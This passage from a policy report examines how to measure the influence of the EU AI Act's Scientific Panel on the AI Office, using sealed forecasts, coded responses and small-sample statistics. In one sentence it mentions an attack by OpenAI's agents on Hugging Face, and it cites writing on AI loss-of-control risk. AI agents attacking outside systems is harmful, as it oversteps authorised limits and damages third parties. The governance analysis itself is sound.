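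Cutting advisory committees can make advice harder to trace. President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate at least a third of the advisory committees that the law didn't require. Moulton warned in *Closing the door on advice* that this would drive outside advice "into the shadows", where agencies would still be consulting people but nobody would know whom.

The best protection is a legal duty to consult or a right to advise unasked, because the authority then can't avoid scrutiny by not asking for advice. The NTSB and GAO have kept issuing recommendations that agencies find inconvenient, but both still depend on legislators for money and rules. The budget in GAO's *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan* would mean almost 150 fewer full-time posts. In 2024, Congress ended one of the transportation secretary's annual reports on the status of NTSB recommendations, in the same law that put the replies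 to those recommendations online.

### The features compared

The table rates how strong the evidence is that each feature has an effect on its own. Many of the bodies combine several features, and the list of bodies includes only the clearest examples.

| Feature | Bodies that have it | Traceability | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific question | FDA committees, BEREC | Higher: strong evidence | Possibly higher: weak evidence |
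| Recorded vote | FDA committees | Higher: strong evidence | Unknown |
| Numbered recommendations | NTSB, GAO, High-Level Expert Group on AI | Higher if each item makes one request: strong evidence | Unknown |
| Draft legal text | Chairs of the EU code of practice, National Security Commission on AI | Higher for wording, though not for who had the idea: strong evidence | Probably higher: moderate evidence |
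| Duty to respond | NTSB, ICANN's governmental committee | Higher: strong evidence | Possibly higher: weak evidence |
| Deadline | NTSB, British select committees | Higher: moderate evidence | Possibly higher: weak evidence |
| Public tracker | NTSB, GAO, ICANN's governmental committee | Higher: strong evidence | Possibly higher: weak evidence |
| Early timing | Many Commission expert groups | Lower: moderate evidence | Probably higher: weak evidence |
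| Right to raise issues unasked | NTSB, British select committees, EU Scientific Panel | Little direct effect | Possibly lower, although influence may be greater: weak evidence |
| Access to confidential data | GAO, NTSB, EU Scientific Panel | Lower if the advice is secret: strong evidence | Possibly higher: weak evidence |
| Independent secretariat | NTSB, GAO | Higher: moderate evidence | Unknown |
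| Published dissent | Commission expert groups, though members seldom use it | Higher: moderate evidence | Possibly lower: weak evidence |

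## How could an advisory body on frontier AI be built so that its influence can be measured?

The AI Act's Scientific Panel has several features that make advice easy to trace. Its members can raise issues unasked, they vote on formal warnings, and the AI Office has a deadline for dealing with each warning. But the Office doesn't have to explain why it rejects a warning, and nobody has to record what officials intended to do before they read it. The Commission could fix both problems with some extra paperwork, probably without changing the act.

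### What the AI Office has to answer

The panel can reach officials in three ways. It can give opinions, for example on how to test models, ask the AI Office to obtain documents or information from a company, or send a qualified alert, which is its strongest tool. It may send an alert when it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the act's strictest rules, according to the European Commission's *Article 90*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedures.

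| | Opinion | Request for company information | Qualified alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who must agree | No fixed number | One third (20 of 60) | Simple majority (31 of 60) |
| Deadline for the AI Office | None | Two weeks | Two weeks |
| Reasons if the Office says no | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Report to the AI Board | Not required | On all requests and decisions | Only on measures the Office takes |
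| Publication | The opinion, with exceptions, but no reply | Not required | Unclear for the alert, not required for the reply |

The Office must give the panel an explanation when it refuses to ask a company for documents, but not when it takes no action on an alert that at least 31 experts have endorsed. Under Article 19 of the regulation, it either launches a measure, such as a request for information or an evaluation of the model, or closes the alert. Three panel members advise on any measure it launches and can see what becomes of the alert, but their formal role ends if the Office closes it. Members therefore learn least about the alerts that failed, which a researcher would most want to understand.

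The two-week deadline also doesn't guarantee a quick decision. The Office can first ask the panel for more information, and the alert then doesn't count as complete until the panel supplies it. An alert could therefore stay open for months without anyone missing a deadline.

Article 90 of the act provides only that the Commission "may" use its powers. The preamble goes further, with alerts from the panel that "trigger follow-ups, such as investigations" (*Recital 163*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), but a recital can't turn that "may" into a duty.

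### Do other rules fill the gaps?

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which contains the procedures for evaluating models and fining their developers, includes no duty to answer the panel, though it is the most likely place for one. A company that builds products on another developer's model and complains about that developer can give its views before the Commission closes the resulting proceedings. The panel has no such right, even if its alert led to the proceedings. An accused company can inspect the Commission's file but not the panel's internal documents, so a dispute over a fine wouldn't necessarily reveal what the panel had advised.

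The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in the same month. Its stated aim was to make the act simpler to apply, for example by relaxing companies' duty to ensure that staff understand AI. That gives little reason to expect new duties towards the panel.

General EU law helps a little, because EU institutions must give reasons for their legal acts and anyone can ask the Commission for documents. But closing an alert is probably an internal step rather than a legal act, and the Commission can normally withhold documents whose release would harm an investigation or a company's commercial interests. A persistent researcher might obtain a few replies through document requests, but not a complete set.

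The panel could close some of the gaps itself, because it has to adopt rules of procedure and the European Commission has to publish them. The Commission's page on the panel, as updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' biographies and declarations of interest, but the rules of procedure don't appear to be public yet. The rules need the agreement of the panel's secretariat, which the AI Office provides jointly with the Joint Research Centre, so the Office can block a rule it dislikes. It could also use the same process to promise a short explanation for every alert it closes.

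### A plan for measuring the panel's influence

The plan below applies the sealed record from the 100-decision example to the panel's procedures, so that outsiders could calculate a shift rate as well as an agreement rate.

1. The secretariat logs each item of advice as it arrives, with a number, a date and a single request. The log includes informal advice, such as the questions that panel members contributed to the Office's letters to OpenAI and Anthropic. It also includes draft alerts that failed to win a majority, since a log of successful drafts would hide much of the panel's disagreement.
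2. Before reading the advice, the officials responsible fill in a one-page form and seal it. They record what they know about the risk, which action they expect to take in the next three months, and how likely they are to take it.
3. The Office publishes a coded response within two weeks. The codes distinguish action that officials had already planned from action they hadn't. They also separate the reasons for doing nothing: weak evidence, a risk the Office is handling another way, or a lack of legal power.
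4. The Office publishes the number, date and code at once and holds back sensitive text for a fixed period, such as a year. Anyone who wants to keep the text secret for longer has to justify it to someone outside the enforcement team.
5. Two outside researchers, who haven't seen the forms or the codes, separately judge whether the Office followed each item in full, in part or not at all. They do this after three months and again after a year, because the FDA's disagreements with its committees changed direction with a longer follow-up. Only then do they open the forms.

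Sealing the staff's position is the hardest part. When the Office asks the panel a question, officials can fill in the form before sending the question. When the panel sends an unprompted alert, officials don't know which subject to write about. The secretariat could first tell them only the model's name and the type of risk, and give them two days to complete the form. The regulation already requires the Office to provide a secure interface for alerts, and that interface could withhold the full text until an official submits the form.

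Outsiders also need to know that nobody has rewritten a form afterwards. The Office could publish a cryptographic hash of each form, a short string of characters computed from the text. Changing even one word of the form would produce a different hash. Adding some random characters to the text before computing the hash would keep the form's contents secret.

Officials may still fill in the form strategically. To look well prepared, they might claim to have planned everything, which would make the panel look useless, or, to justify the panel's budget, they might claim to have planned nothing. Fixed options make vague answers harder, and the percentages let researchers check officials' forecasts against what they do when no alert arrives.

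The staff's position must also come from people who aren't on the panel. According to 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2*, the AI Office gave a lead scientific post to Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford. The panel's member list, as updated in November, also includes an Alessandro Abate. If they are the same person, a form Abate helped to fill in could already contain the panel's advice. The arrangement may be proper and may help officials understand the panel, but it would make the two sets of views harder to separate.

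The sealed forms show what officials expected to do, which may differ from what they would have done. A lottery could provide a better comparison. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, and the Office must consider the panel's capacity when deciding which requests to grant. If it receives more suitable requests than 60 part-time experts can handle, it could choose among the less urgent ones at random. Researchers could then compare how authorities handled the cases that received help and those that didn't. Random selection would be indefensible for an urgent danger, so researchers would learn little about the effect of alerts.

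### What ten alerts can show

Suppose the panel sends ten alerts over several years and the Office follows eight. The agreement rate for these alerts is 80%, but ten cases are too few to estimate precisely how often the Office tends to follow alerts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

If the Office follows eight out of ten alerts, the lower limit of the 95% confidence interval is the rate at which it would have only a 2.5% chance of following eight or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have the same chance of following eight or fewer. An Office that ignores more than half of all alerts could plausibly produce this result, and so could one that follows nearly all of them. With 80 out of 100, the interval would narrow to about 71% to 87%, but the panel may never send 100 alerts.

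The shift rate would be even less certain because it uses only the disputed cases. If officials had planned to do nothing about four of the ten alerts and changed their minds about three of those, the shift rate would be 75%, with an interval from about 19% to 99%. These calculations also assume that the alerts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is doubtful when several concern the same company or incident.

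Comparisons over time would have the same problem. The Commission might start giving reasons for closing alerts and then follow eight out of ten instead of five. Even if giving reasons had no effect, a difference at least that large would appear by chance about a third of the time.

The percentages on the sealed forms give more information from a small sample. If officials put the average chance that they would act anyway at 55%, they would be expected to act on about 5.5 of the ten cases without the alerts. If they act on eight, the difference of 2.5 is a rough first estimate of how many actions the alerts caused. The estimate would be too low if officials overstated how likely they were to act anyway.

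### Following each alert

With so few alerts, researchers could use process tracing on every one instead of only the famous cases. The value of a piece of evidence depends on how much more likely it is if the alert mattered than if it didn't. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds, and the Office then asks the company for the same documents that the alert mentioned. Newspapers had also called for those documents, so the request is perhaps one and a half times as likely if the alert mattered, which raises the probability that it mattered from 50% to 60%. An internal email repeating a technical detail found only in the alert might be ten times as likely, which would raise the probability from 50% to 91%. The multipliers are a matter of judgement, but stating them lets critics challenge them.

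Process tracing can also detect effects that the codes miss. The Office might close an alert and later use the alert's reasoning in guidelines for all companies, or a company might hear about the alert and withdraw a feature before the Office acts. To trace these effects, researchers would need access to confidential files. The Commission could give a few of them access under a confidentiality declaration like the one panel members sign, and let them publish their conclusions without the underlying documents.

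### What makes frontier AI harder

When the Office obtains information from a company at the Scientific Panel's request, only the member leading the task and two other members can see it, for a limited time. An alert based on that information would still need 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who hadn't seen it. On an FDA committee, by contrast, everyone votes on the same briefing papers. A close vote on the Scientific Panel may therefore reflect members' reluctance to rely on evidence they can't check, rather than a weak case.

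AI develops quickly, which shortens the time in which advice can matter. A company may replace a model before the Office has finished considering an alert about it, and the outside researchers would need a separate code for such cases. Officials should also complete their form only a few days before they read the advice. If they completed it a month earlier, the researchers could credit the panel with a change that a new incident had caused.

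The same few experts often advise in several places, and some also write in public. Maarten Herbosch, a member of the panel, argued in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026) that the act required companies to report the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face but may not require them to report future incidents. If the Commission later changes its guidance on reporting, the article might be part of the reason. The log should therefore list members' public statements on the subjects of their advice.

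Stricter independence rules would make the pool smaller still. The Commission has to consider whether experts who evaluate models on its behalf share ownership, staff or resources with AI companies, and whether they have had contracts with them over at least the previous 12 months. People who have tested the most advanced models often did so under an agreement with the developer. But the researchers who code the outcomes don't have to come from this pool, because judging whether the Office requested the information an alert called for takes careful reading more than expertise in AI.

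Companies hold most of the data that the panel needs. To get it, the panel has to show that it needs the information for its task and isn't asking for more than necessary. Even then, the Office "may" prepare a request to the company but doesn't have to. Poor information could make the panel seem to have little influence, so researchers should record which requests the Office refused.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers incidents that happen while a company is testing its models. If they conclude that it doesn't, the Office might accept the panel's science and still close the alert, so the coded response needs an option for a lack of legal power. Alerts also concern models, whereas *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) describes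 a shift in the problem from models to agents. The EU panel could still send an alert about an agent, but it would have to connect the danger to the underlying model.

### Stronger powers instead of advice

Some experts and campaigners want authorities to do more than listen. Uuk summarises an open letter that the non-profits The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain sent to EU leaders in November 2026. The non-profits asked the Commission to follow up its information requests, if necessary, with every power it has, from evaluations to fines and removing models from the market. They also argued that the act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU should be able to verify those claims about, for example, computing power and test results.

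Yoshua Bengio went further in September and called for governments to license frontier AI, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing would require companies to get an authority's permission before going ahead. The open letter also supports Canada's proposal for a Technology Stability Board for AI. If this board resembles the Financial Stability Board, whose name it echoes, its recommendations wouldn't bind governments, and measuring its influence would require a similar log.

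Another alternative to advice is resident evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems, as bank supervisors do at some of the largest banks. They can see test results that a company would never volunteer and notice a problem before anyone knows enough to ask about it. These are considerable advantages over a panel that has to justify every request for documents.

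The Commission already has some of the powers it would need for this. Its 2026 procedures let it appoint panel members directly to evaluate a model, with access that can include everything the company gives its own employees. It can make the company switch off logs that would show what the evaluators did. In urgent cases, it can order a company to keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. The panel can't make the Commission use these powers, though.

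Binding powers would probably make the panel slower and more cautious. The panel can now send an alert on a reasoned suspicion. Before the Commission fines a company, it has to present its findings, give the company at least 21 days to respond and let it inspect the file. If the panel's votes had similar consequences, companies would demand similar protection, and members might wait for proof before they voted. EU case law also limits the Commission's power to delegate discretionary decisions to other bodies. Part-time scientists serving in a personal capacity are also harder to hold accountable than officials who answer to Parliament.

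Resident evaluators bring risks of their own. They may start to depend on the company's goodwill, especially if it can end their access. They would come from the same small pool as the advisers, and the Commission has to take panel members off a task if evaluating a model would compromise their independence. Their influence would also be hard to measure, because a company that knows someone is watching may fix a problem before the evaluator reports it, and no document would show the change.

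A smaller step would keep the panel advisory but make it harder to ignore. If two thirds of the members (40 of 60) backed an alert, the Office would have to send the company a request for information or publish its reasons for refusing. A request is a relatively small burden on the company, and the Office would still decide what to do with the answers. Members might soften alerts to reach 40 votes, which would be visible only if the secretariat also logged earlier drafts.
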